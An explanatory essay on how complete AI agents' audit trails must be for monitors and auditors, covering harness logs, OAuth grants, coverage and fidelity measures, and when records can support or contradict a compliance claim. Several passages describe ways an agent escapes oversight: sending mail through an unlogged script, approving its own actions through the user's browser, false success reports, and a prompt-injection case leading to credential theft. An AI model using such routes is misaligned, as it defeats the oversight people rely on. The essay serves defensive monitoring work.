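# How Complete Audit Trails Must Be to Monitor AI Agents, and How Identity and Credential Systems Supply the Records

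## Agents, logs, credentials and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its outputs cause actions in other systems, such as reading files, running commands, sending email or changing database entries. The people responsible for an agent rarely watch it directly. They rely on records that software writes while the agent works, and they can check its conduct only as far as those records allow. Audit trails record what happened, and identity and credential systems supply the facts that link an action to a particular agent and to the person it acts for.

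### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model can output a request to call a tool but needs a harness to execute the call. The harness is the software that runs the agent. It calls the model, carries out the tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent makes the same distinction, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

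*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request and standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

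In Bolin's worked example, the user wants a diagram in a project's README file, and the model first calls a tool to read that file. The harness adds two entries to the conversation. The first contains the tool's name, the command, the folder to run it in and an identifier for the call, and the second contains the same identifier and the text that came back. Both entries are there because the model's next step uses them. Codex replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a shorter list of items, so anyone who wants the detail later needs a separate log.

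The user mostly reads the agent's closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for", which is also model output. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) starts from the familiar failure in which an agent hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. The agent's own summary is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

### Debugging logs and audit trails

Most software writes logs, and most logs are meant to help developers work out why something broke. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes such logs as free or loosely structured text that a program emits at whatever points its code specifies, with no guarantee that every event is recorded. An audit record is for auditors, regulators and incident responders, who need to establish what happened and under whose authority, possibly long afterwards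 and with access to only part of the system.

Tallam sets four requirements for such a record. It should follow one fixed schema so that a program can search and compare records. The system should produce it for every decision by design, without relying on a developer to remember to add a line of code. A cryptographic seal should make later changes detectable. The fourth and hardest requirement is that an auditor who has only some of the records should still be able to put bounds on what the system did. These are design goals for an architecture that Tallam proposes, whereas the usual practice, by Tallam's account, is to take a stream of logs and tag it for compliance.

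In practice, an audit trail is all the records that someone can later use to reconstruct an agent's actions, whichever systems wrote them. Much of it may be ordinary logs set up for another purpose.

Software has an advantage over human staff in record-keeping, because developers can build an agent to record its activities automatically and in detail. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes this point but describes visibility into agents as still limited. Whether a harness keeps a log depends on its design, and writers disagree about whether logging is a basic function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes logging and tracing every step among the harness's basic functions. De Macedo's definition, intended to give necessary and sufficient conditions, requires a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the model's context and at least one control that works even if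 the model does not follow instructions. It treats an auditable record as optional. De Macedo's definition is the safer one for planning how to monitor an agent, because it allows for harnesses that keep no records.

### Credentials, tokens and grants

Before an agent can send mail from a company account, it has to show the mail system that it has permission. A credential is what the agent presents to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a key, a certificate or a token. The crudest arrangement is to give the agent the user's password, but the agent can then do everything the user can do, and the mail system cannot tell the two apart.

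A token is a piece of data that stands for a narrower permission, usually for a limited time. The example in the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the body that sets many of the internet's standards, is a person who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The person does not give the printing service a password. Instead the person logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token for this one delegation. The server in the middle is the authorization server. The permission that it issues and records is a grant, which usually travels inside the token. (The founding standard, by Hardt (2012), in *OAuth 2.0*, uses "authorization grant" a little more narrowly, for what an application hands in to obtain its token.)

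Agent software has adopted this arrangement largely unchanged. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, gives each party an OAuth role. The agent's side is the client, which makes requests on behalf of a user. The tool's side is the server that accepts tokens and answers the requests. The authorization server, which may be a separate system, deals with the user where necessary and issues the tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guidance on the protocol, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the tool's server to a bouncer. Like a passport office and a bouncer, the two servers keep separate records, so the authorization server can list the tokens it issued and the tool's server can list the requests it received.

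### One email, from request to delivery

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a contract to a supplier. At least four systems could record what happens next, and each has direct access to some facts that the others don't.

The harness receives the request first, and its log can record the user's words, the time and the account used. The company that runs the model also receives those words, but no other downstream system does. If nobody stores them, nobody can later compare what the user asked for with what the agent did.

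The harness passes the request to the model, which returns a tool call to send a message, with a file attached, to a specific address. The model's provider can record the whole prompt and output, and it may have access to information that the harness lacks. In Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt. But the provider may not keep any of this. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted into what OpenAI calls zero data retention, the company stores a decryption key but not the data.

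Next, the harness carries out the call. The provider's record can show what the model proposed, but a person or a rule may then have refused the call or changed its address. Only the harness can directly record whether the call ran, in what form, on which machine, and whether somebody clicked to approve it.

The mail service accepts the request only with a valid token, which the harness obtains from the authorization server. A token can be used for many calls until it expires, so the harness may have obtained it hours earlier. The authorization server can record which user signed in and how, which software asked for access, what permission the user gave and when that permission expires. Because the server does not handle the email itself, one entry in its log may correspond to one message or to forty.

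The last system in the chain is the mail gateway, the server that passes an organization's mail to the outside world. It checks the token and sends the message. Its record can hold the sender's account, the recipient's address, the size of the attachment and the reply from the supplier's mail server. That reply is the best evidence in the chain that the message left and that another machine accepted it, since the harness has only the mail tool's output. But the gateway has no access to the conversation that led to the message. If the token names the user and not the agent, the gateway's entry looks the same as if the user had sent the contract by hand.

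If the agent sent the contract to the supplier's competitor because two people in the address book have similar names, the gateway's record would show the wrong address but nothing to mark it as wrong. The harness log would contain both the user's request and the address in the tool call, so an investigator could find the mistake by comparing them. The investigator would have to check the authorization server to find out whether the user had ever allowed the agent to send mail outside the company.

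Matching these entries requires an identifier that they share. The identifier in Bolin's example links a tool call to its output inside the harness, but the gateway can't use it unless someone arranges for it to be sent with the request. The systems may also have different owners. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a simple exchange between a user and an application, and that its authorization relationships may cross several systems and organizations.

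### Live monitors and later audits

A monitor is a person, a rule or a model that reads records to find actions that should not have happened. A live monitor does this while the agent works, and it can stop an action that has to pass through it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live monitor called Aegis, a program that sits between the model's tool call and the software that would execute it. Aegis checks the contents of each call against a policy, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. In tests it stopped all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model takes seconds to respond, so delay does not seem like a reason to go without such a monitor. However, 48 selected attacks are weak evidence of how well it would stop an adversary who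 knows it is there.

A later audit is meant to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and who is responsible, but it cannot stop the action. Nian and colleagues start from a case close to the one above, in which a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The auditor has time to combine records from several systems and look for patterns that no single call reveals, but can use only the records that survive. Nobody can recreate evidence that no system captured when the action took place.

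*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to combine agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, so that governments, companies and the public would have better information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's outputs, which can be as simple as a header on a request to a service, and it shows the recipient that an agent is acting, or which one. Real-time monitoring flags bad behavior as it occurs and may interrupt it. Activity logs let people trace an incident to its source afterwards. The measures support one another. For instance, detecting collusion requires identifiers to establish which agents dealt with each other. The company running an agent has access, in principle, to all its inputs and outputs, while a tool provider has only the requests that reach its own service,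 and the paper suggests that both keep logs. It presents these measures as options for further study, not as rules for immediate adoption, largely because detailed records of an agent can amount to detailed records of its user.

Real-time monitoring does not require stored logs. A messaging service can delete a harmful message as soon as a filter flags it and keep no copy of the chat. This protects privacy but leaves a later auditor with nothing to read. A real-time filter also checks only the description of an action that some system passes to it, so it misses any action that bypasses that system.

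Suppose the agent does not call the mail tool. Instead, it writes a short script that sends the contract through an outside mail service, and runs the script with its command-line tool. The harness log then contains one command with a file name in it, and the company's mail gateway has no record because the message never passed through it. A monitor that counts outgoing emails at the gateway finds none, just as it would if the agent had sent nothing. A monitor can only detect actions that some system has recorded. A trail is complete when every action a policy covers has left a record with the fields needed to judge it. The questions are how complete a trail has to be before the absence of an entry counts as evidence that nothing happened, and which systems can supply the records that the harness does not.

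## What makes an audit trail complete

Accountants faced this problem long before AI agents existed. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains two claims that auditors test separately under the international standard ISA 315. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions happened, and completeness means that every transaction that should be recorded has been. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the sales ledger and looks for the customer order and dispatch note behind it. To test completeness, the auditor picks customer orders and checks that each one reached the ledger. A sample drawn from the ledger cannot reveal a missing sale, because the ledger contains only sales that somebody entered.

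*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the distinction to agents. Suppose an auditor has a harness log and the log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. The auditor needs both logs to test occurrence, by checking that each email in the harness log matches a delivery at the gateway, and to test completeness, by checking that each delivery matches an entry in the harness log.

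An agent's audit trail can be incomplete in coverage, the share of in-scope actions that left any record, or in fidelity, the share of the needed fields that a record holds. An entry that reads "email sent, 10:02" counts towards coverage but can't show whether the agent followed a rule about recipients. Financial auditors have to check for both problems. The US audit regulator's standard on evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who relies on a company's own data to test whether the data are accurate and complete, and to evaluate whether they are precise and detailed enough for the audit.

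Completeness is separate from integrity, which means that nobody has changed the records since a system wrote them. A log can have perfect integrity and still lack half of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness omit or invent entries as it wrote its log, and the log's tamper check still passed every time.

### The five dimensions

Nian and colleagues derive five dimensions of auditability from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. They argue that a defensible verdict covers an action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. Each of these parts requires something different of the audit trail.

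| Dimension | The auditor's question | How a trail can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but not the query or the data returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits retries, approvals or handovers between agents |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it complied? | A rule requires prior approval, and the log has no approval field |
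| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows the agent that made the call but not the agent that delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the records? | The log is an ordinary database table that anyone with access can edit |

The dimensions depend on one another. If somebody could have altered the records, the answers to the other four questions are unreliable. An auditor can't check actions or phases against a policy if the trail doesn't record them. Attribution is separate from compliance, since an auditor may establish that an email broke a rule without finding out who caused the agent to send it.

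### The formal measures

Nian and colleagues model a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. A record entry preserves some fields of one or more steps. For any step $s$, $\hat F(s)$ is the set of all its fields that the trail preserves, in any entry. Two partial entries from different systems can therefore together give a full account of a step, if someone can match them.

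$S_{rel}$ is the set of policy-relevant steps in the run, and $S_{cov}$ is the set of those with at least one preserved field. The Action Coverage Rate is

$$ACR = \frac{|S_{cov}|}{|S_{rel}|}$$

Record Fidelity looks only at the covered steps. $F_{obs}(s)$ is the smallest set of fields from which an auditor could reconstruct the step's effect on the outside world, and the measure averages the share of those fields that survive:

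$$RF = \frac{1}{|S_{cov}|} \sum_{s \in S_{cov}} \frac{|F_{obs}(s) \cap \hat F(s)|}{|F_{obs}(s)|}$$

For context, the model divides the run into segments, which are unbroken stretches of steps in the same phase, such as gathering data or waiting for approval. An auditor has observed a segment if the trail is enough to infer both that it took place and which phase it was. With $I$ for all segments and $I_{obs}$ for the observed ones, Lifecycle Phase Coverage is

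$$LPC = \frac{|I_{obs}|}{|I|}$$

Gap Burden (GB) is the total length of the unobserved segments, measured in steps or time. It supplements LPC, which doesn't account for segment length. A run with nine of ten segments observed has an LPC of 0.9 whether the missing segment lasted one step or a thousand.

For policies, the model covers only structural rules, which a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Each rule has three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. The Structural Policy Decidability Rate is the share of the policy set $\Pi$ that gets one of the first two results:

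$$SPDR = \frac{|\Pi_{decided}|}{|\Pi|}$$

### A worked example

In a hypothetical run, a purchasing agent takes 20 policy-relevant actions. It reads 8 files, runs 6 database queries and sends 4 emails. A helper program then uploads 2 files to an outside site because they are too large to email. Four fields are enough to reconstruct each action: the tool, its arguments, the time and the outcome.

The harness log has all four fields for the 6 queries. For the 8 file reads and 4 emails it has the tool, the time and a success code, but no arguments, so the file paths and recipients are missing. The helper program writes no log, and the 2 uploads left no record. The company has three rules:

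- The agent may email only company addresses.
- It may read files only in its own project folder.
- It may not delete rows from the customer database.

The harness log covers 18 of 20 actions, for an ACR of 0.90. Six of the 18 entries have all four fields and 12 have three, so RF is (6 + 12 × 0.75) / 18, or 0.83. If the run's four segments are reading, querying, sending and uploading, the log shows three of them, for an LPC of 0.75 and a Gap Burden of 2 steps.

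An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the agent broke the email rule, because the log omits recipients, or the folder rule, because it omits paths, even though the scores look respectable. The auditor can decide the database rule only because one of the six recorded queries deleted rows, and a single recorded violation is enough. SPDR is therefore one in three. If all six queries had been harmless, it would have been zero, because the auditor could not have ruled out a deletion among actions missing from the log. The log is in fact complete for this rule, since it contains every query, but an auditor who has only the log cannot know that.

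The company also has a mail gateway that every email must pass through. It records all four fields for each of the 4 emails, which all went to company addresses.

| Measure | Harness log | Gateway log | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Coverage Rate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Record Fidelity | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Lifecycle Phase Coverage | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Gap Burden (steps) | 2 | 16 | 2 |
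| Actions with every field | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Policies decided | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The gateway covers only a fifth of the actions, but its records are enough to decide as many policies as the harness log. It is also the only source that can establish compliance, because it has every email and the company knows that it does. Completeness therefore depends on the policy being checked, whereas the coverage rate pools all the deployment's relevant actions. Averaging over the fields in each record can likewise hide gaps that matter to a policy. In the harness log, 12 of the 18 entries lacked only a quarter of their fields, but two of the three rules depended on those fields.

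### One missing field

Proposition 1 of Nian and colleagues gives the general reason the email and folder rules failed. Deciding a structural policy $\pi$ requires a set of fields $F_\pi$. If one of these fields is missing from the records of all the steps that could supply them, the policy is undecidable, because a decision requires recovering every field in $F_\pi$.

They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it matters to anyone who designs a record format. If the format has no field for recipients, no rule about recipients can be checked in any run, however many events are stored. Current standards work has such a gap. Zhao points to a draft from an IETF working group, the AI Identity Management System, which lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. They include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A trail with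 only those seven fields could not show whether an agent followed the email rule above.

Proposition 1 describes only one way a format can fail, so a format that avoids it may still be inadequate. The proposition applies only when a required field is missing from every relevant step. If one of the four email entries had included a recipient, the proposition would not apply, but the auditor would still not know the other three recipients. The proposition also depends on a correct list of required fields. An auditor who knows that a person approved every email can confirm compliance with a rule that outside emails need approval without seeing any addresses, even though the rule seems to require the recipient.

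*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) measured what happens when a trail keeps the events but loses the detail. It studied ledgers, which are condensed accounts of a run that a model writes once so that others can check them against many policies. On runs by computer-use agents, checkers that used a structured ledger scored 0.743 at detecting violations, against 0.896 for a checker that read the raw log, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model writing the ledger had access to every tool call, but the ledger lost evidence from file contents and command outputs, which made up most of the raw log. Adding back the actions that changed something raised the score to 0.855 but made the ledger nearly as long as the log. In a second set of runs, where users also acted through tools, the ledgers often omitted who had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms on one policy.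 These ledgers were summaries written by models, so the size of the loss may not carry over to ordinary harness logs.

### Blocked attempts, silent gaps and unlisted actions

Completeness is harder to judge when an agent tries something and fails. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. A trail that contains only the final email doesn't show that anything was blocked. That trail may be complete for a rule about what leaves the company, since the blocked email never left, but it lacks the most important evidence for a rule against rewording a message to get past a block. A policy has to specify whether it covers attempts or only effects before anyone can call a trail complete.

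SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, can leave gaps in its saved record. It accepts only one tool call at a time. In one run that Dai and colleagues examined, the model sent three calls in one reply. The harness rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but its saved record contained neither the reply nor the rejection. SWE-agent rejected replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of the 28 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, so the record of effects was still complete and accurate. The researchers found the gaps only because they kept a separate copy of the traffic outside the harness.

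When a log contains no approval, an auditor may be unable to tell whether nobody approved the action or someone did and the harness did not record it. Lifecycle Phase Coverage cannot separate the two cases because it counts only phases that took place. Nian and colleagues suggest that systems could write explicit markers when a phase begins and ends, but they leave the problem open. Zhao constructs a case in which no surviving record shows permission for an email, but a storage migration has destroyed the authorization server's log for that hour. Zhao treats compliance as undecidable and the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Reporting a violation would be an error because the permission may have existed.

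A record format can distinguish what is false from what is unknown. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gives each fact that a policy might depend on one of three values: true, false or unknown. An approval field that reads "none" makes it false that the action was approved, whereas a missing field leaves this unknown. The method also distinguishes reasons a fact may be unknown: it may be subjective, it may lie in the future, another site may hold it, or the log may have missed it. No logging system can record future facts, but better records can supply those the log missed, and access to the other site can supply those held there.

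The most awkward gaps are actions nobody thought to put in scope. Nian and colleagues list tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, but each deployment specifies its own set. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes keeping records at points that a list of tool calls may leave out, such as when an agent writes to its memory, when the harness shortens a long conversation and when it returns to an earlier state. With those records, an auditor could trace a prohibited action back to untrusted text the agent had saved in memory, or see that the harness had dropped a rule when it shortened the conversation.

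Leaving an action off the list raises the coverage rate. If the company in the worked example had not thought to list uploads, its harness log would have scored 18 out of 18. Nian and colleagues give a run with no policy-relevant actions a score of 1, so an operator who lists nothing gets a perfect result. A coverage rate therefore means little without the list of actions used to calculate it.

### Whether these are the right dimensions

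Nian and colleagues defend their choice of five dimensions by pointing out that each can fail while the others hold. They include some other candidates within the five, counting timeliness, for example, as a measure under policy checkability. They treat privacy as a constraint on how records are designed. The argument works only if their verdict has the right parts, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof of this.

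The model does not seem to cover occurrence, because it defines every record entry as a partial observation of steps in the run and so has no place for an entry about an action that never happened. The measures also do not test whether a value is correct. Fidelity, for example, counts a recipient field as present even if the address is wrong. Dai and colleagues distinguish three ways a record can be wrong (omission, rewriting and fabrication), and the coverage and fidelity rates measure only omission. The integrity levels concern changes made after an entry is written, so they do not help with an entry that was false from the start.

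The measures also may not capture links between actions. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) imagines one agent that is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A violation occurs if information from the documents reaches the desk, but a full record of each action does not establish whether it did. Janssen argues that a record can establish this only if it labels events in the rule's own terms, such as "confidential source", and includes the relations between them, such as which text was derived from which. Proposition 1 can accommodate this if the relation counts as a required field, but an auditor who checked only coverage and fidelity would find nothing wrong. Janssen has designed an experiment to test whether experts can answer such questions from plain logs, but has not reported results.

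*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario with a similar gap in attribution. A developer asks an agent to summarize issues reported on GitHub, and one of them contains hidden instructions to steal the developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history. The agent follows the instructions, and the log contains only legitimate-looking tool calls. Tracing responsibility from tool to agent to user would lead to the developer, who did not ask for the theft or the deletion. Nian and colleagues allow for wider attribution that maps which component's output influenced which action, but they give no formula for measuring it.

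Tallam is more concrete, specifying that each record should include the full chain of delegation, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, whether each enforcing system carried out the decision, identifiers that connect the record to related ones, and a cryptographic seal. A developer can implement this list more directly than the five dimensions. The dimensions are still a useful checklist for finding what a design has left out, provided that the designer adds a check on occurrence and records the links between actions.

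### The unknown total

Coverage in the worked example could be calculated as 0.90 only because the example gave the true total of 20. An auditor with only the harness log would see 18 entries and could not tell that two were missing. Lifecycle Phase Coverage has the same weakness because it divides by the number of segments that took place, and so does Gap Burden because it sums over segments that nobody observed.

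Nian and colleagues formally define a run as auditable when seven of their measures meet thresholds set for the deployment. One of the seven is the coverage rate, which nobody can confirm from the trail alone, so the trail alone also can't establish that a run is auditable. They offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

Researchers can find the total number of actions in an experiment, as Dai and colleagues did by keeping their own ledger of what passed between harness and model. An operator can find it for one class of action by sending every such action through a gateway that keeps its own log. For everything else, the total is at best an estimate, which requires a second record to compare with the first. A vendor who claims to log 99 percent of an agent's actions must therefore have counted the other 1 percent somewhere else. Some checks do not require the total. Record Fidelity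 divides only by the actions that left a record, and before the agent first runs, anyone can compare a record format with the fields that a policy requires.

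## What a monitor can conclude from an incomplete trail

A monitor depends on what some system has recorded, so the trail limits the share of harmful actions that even a perfect monitor can catch. It also limits which claims about an agent an auditor can prove or refute.

### The ceiling on detection

Suppose a monitor judges each action from that action's own record. It can catch a harmful action only if some system recorded the action and the record has the fields needed to judge it, and even then it may not recognize the harm. Let $c$ be the share of harmful actions that left a record, $f$ the share of those records with the needed fields, and $r$ the share of harmful actions that the monitor detects when it has such a record. Then

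$$\text{detection rate} = c \times f \times r$$

This formula and the figures below are illustrative, not published measurements. If $c$ is 0.80, $f$ is 0.75 and $r$ is 0.95, then out of 1,000 harmful actions, 800 leave a record, 600 leave a usable record and the monitor catches 570, a detection rate of 0.57. A perfect monitor would raise the rate only to 0.60, because the other 400 actions left no usable record. With the same monitor, raising $f$ to 0.90 would bring the rate to 0.68.

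The share $f$ is stricter than Record Fidelity, which gives partial credit. A record that lacks even one field the monitor needs does not count towards $f$.

A monitor has more chances to catch a harm that takes several actions. If it had an independent 57 percent chance of catching each of three actions, it would catch at least one of them 92 percent of the time. But the chances may not be independent. For example, an agent that uploads three files through the same unlogged helper program leaves no record of any of them.

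The value of $c$ is hard to find out because operators who measure coverage usually measure it over all actions, harmful or not. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and 100 actions leave no record. Overall coverage is 99 percent. But if 50 of the unrecorded actions are harmful, the trail covers only half of the harmful actions, and a monitor that relies on it can't catch more than those. If all 100 unrecorded actions are harmful, the monitor can't catch any, although overall coverage is still 99 percent. Overall coverage guarantees that some harmful actions were recorded only when there are fewer missing actions than harmful ones. With 20 missing, at least 80 of the 100 harmful actions would have left a record.

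Harmful actions may well be more common among unlogged actions than logged ones, because an agent trying to avoid detection would have a reason to use scripts and other routes that the harness does not log.

A low detection score doesn't show which of the three factors caused it. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for agent auditing, where a sparse record and a weak method can produce the same score. A score of 0.57 could also come from complete records and a monitor that misses 43 percent of the harm in them. In that case the operator should replace the monitor, whereas in the first example the operator should fix the logs.

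### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

A detection rate is an average over many actions, but an auditor often has to reach a verdict on a specific claim, such as "a person approved every external email in March". Zhao works out which verdicts the records allow. The auditor and the operator first have to agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. A claim that every in-scope action met a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

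- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an in-scope action violated the policy.
- **Supported:** the auditor has evidence that the records captured every in-scope action, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao's model has two kinds of record-keeper. The audited party, which is the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records. A world is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

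The central lemma is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" if the records it reads could be the same whether the claim is true or false. Let $R(w)$ be the records that the rule reads in world $w$, and suppose that $R(w_1) = R(w_2)$, but the claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. The rule has the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict. That verdict can't be "supported", which would be wrong in $w_2$, or "contradicted", which would be wrong in $w_1$.

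For example, suppose an agent sends three emails, two with a valid grant and one without, and its log omits the one without. The log would be the same if the agent had sent only the other two, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the third email was sent. The proof does not depend on the quality of the monitor, so it applies equally to an expert, a simple rule and a powerful model.

Researchers in runtime verification, which checks a running program's events against a formal rule, have studied this problem. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor may miss a violation or report one that never happened if it treats a stream with lost events as complete. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that a monitor must sometimes abstain to remain sound.

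### Why one violation can be enough

A monitor needs much less evidence to refute a claim about every action than to support it. Zhao's Proposition 1 concerns a policy that requires a grant for each in-scope action. If the records show an in-scope action, and a grant log that is complete for the relevant period contains no grant covering it, the verdict "contradicted" is correct in every situation consistent with those records.

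The model assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party invents no actions, so the action took place in every such world. A complete grant log that the audited party cannot alter would contain any grant covering the action, so if the log shows none, none existed. Records of other emails make no difference, since one unapproved email makes "every email had approval" false.

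How complete the trail must be depends on the rule. If an agent may email only company addresses, an authentic record of one message sent elsewhere proves a violation, even if every other record is lost. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* gives the general reason. Recorded events are a subset of the events that took place, so any violation they contain is also in the full history.

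A rule that requires approval is different because violating it means acting without approval. If the approval log is incomplete, an approval missing from the log may still have been granted. Proposition 1 therefore requires a complete approval log, but not a complete email log. An auditor who wants to catch violations can concentrate on making the approval log complete.

### What it takes to support a claim

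Zhao's coverage corollary shows why a harness log cannot support such a claim by itself. If every world could contain one more violating action without changing the independent records that a rule reads, a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, that verdict would be wrong. If the claim is true, there is a second world with an extra violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The claim is false there but the records are the same, so by the lemma the rule must return "undecidable".

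A rule that reads only the harness log always meets this condition, however detailed the log is. Signing the log does not change this.

The authorization corollary applies to policies that require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can return "supported", because there is a twin world in which nobody gave the approval and every record is the same, including any note of an approval in the agent's own log. The corollary therefore rules out "supported" when only the agent's chat window recorded the user's click, or when an authorization server recorded permission to send an email but not the recipient.

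Both corollaries give necessary conditions. Zhao notes that a sufficient set of evidence would need more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

A monitor cannot prove some claims even with complete records. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) considers rules that limit the purposes for which someone may use information. An auditor can find a violation when the logged behavior makes no sense for the permitted purpose. But behavior that fits the permitted purpose may also fit others, so the paper calls proving compliance "practically impossible". It considers this a minor problem because the person is at least behaving as though they were following the rule.

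### One claim, five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical case. A firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao rewrites this as a claim that an auditor can check: every email the agent sent to an external address with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does.

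The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. The evidence comes from three separately written logs: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The auditor can conclude that the agent was able to email anyone, but cannot decide the March claim because a configuration contains no record of emails.

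In state B, one email has the same recipient and hash in all three logs. The authorization server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later. That email complied with P-7, but the March claim remains undecidable until the auditor has matched every other delivery.

In State C, the gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but does not identify a grant, and the grant log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant that covers the email. These records contradict the March claim. The chat confirmation does not satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the authorization server. The verdict does not establish whether the user meant to send the email.

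State D is the storage migration described earlier, in which the firm lost an hour of the grant log. The agent's log also lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. A monitor therefore cannot tell whether this email complied.

In state E, the agent's signed log passes verification, but it contains three emails with attachments while the gateway shows four from the same account. No grant matches the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log does not cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the account, in which case the claim does not cover the email. The verdict for this email is undecidable until another record, such as the identity of the software that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

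The email in state C is enough to decide the March claim. Without it, the firm still could not support the claim because of the emails in states D and E. It could have avoided much of that uncertainty by recording a shared identifier on every email and, at the gateway, the software that sent it. Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test is to plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, which may be "undecidable".

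### Where the assumptions may fail

Proposition 1 depends heavily on the accuracy of the independent writers. Suppose each of 10,000 emails had its own approved grant, but the authorization server lost 1 percent of the grant records without anyone noticing. About 100 approved emails would look like violations. An auditor who believed the grant log was complete would wrongly report that the records contradicted the firm's claim.

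The argument for the two corollaries is stronger. A rule that is sound when independent writers can make mistakes must also be sound when they make none. Allowing mistakes therefore cannot make support possible where it was impossible before.

An auditor can partly check whether an independent log is complete. If the system numbers its events, a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* notes that the event may be late rather than lost. It also finds that numbering cannot explain why entries stop. A log that ends at entry 512 looks the same whether nothing else happened or the system stopped working, so the system must also regularly signal that it is running. Neither measure would reveal an email that bypassed the gateway, because the gateway would never have numbered it.

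In the model, an approval recorded for a signed-in account also counts as the approval of that account's holder. An agent that controls the user's browser might be able to press the approval button itself, and the authorization server would record this as the user's consent. The server's log would be complete and every entry would match a real event, but it would be wrong to conclude that a person approved the email.

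The assumption that the audited party invents nothing applies to actions but not to approvals, since the proof of the authorization corollary allows the agent's log to contain an approval that nobody gave. The assumption is doubtful even for actions. Researchers have made a harness write entries for events that did not happen, and an ordinary fault could also produce a false entry, for example if a harness logged an email as sent before the mail server rejected it.

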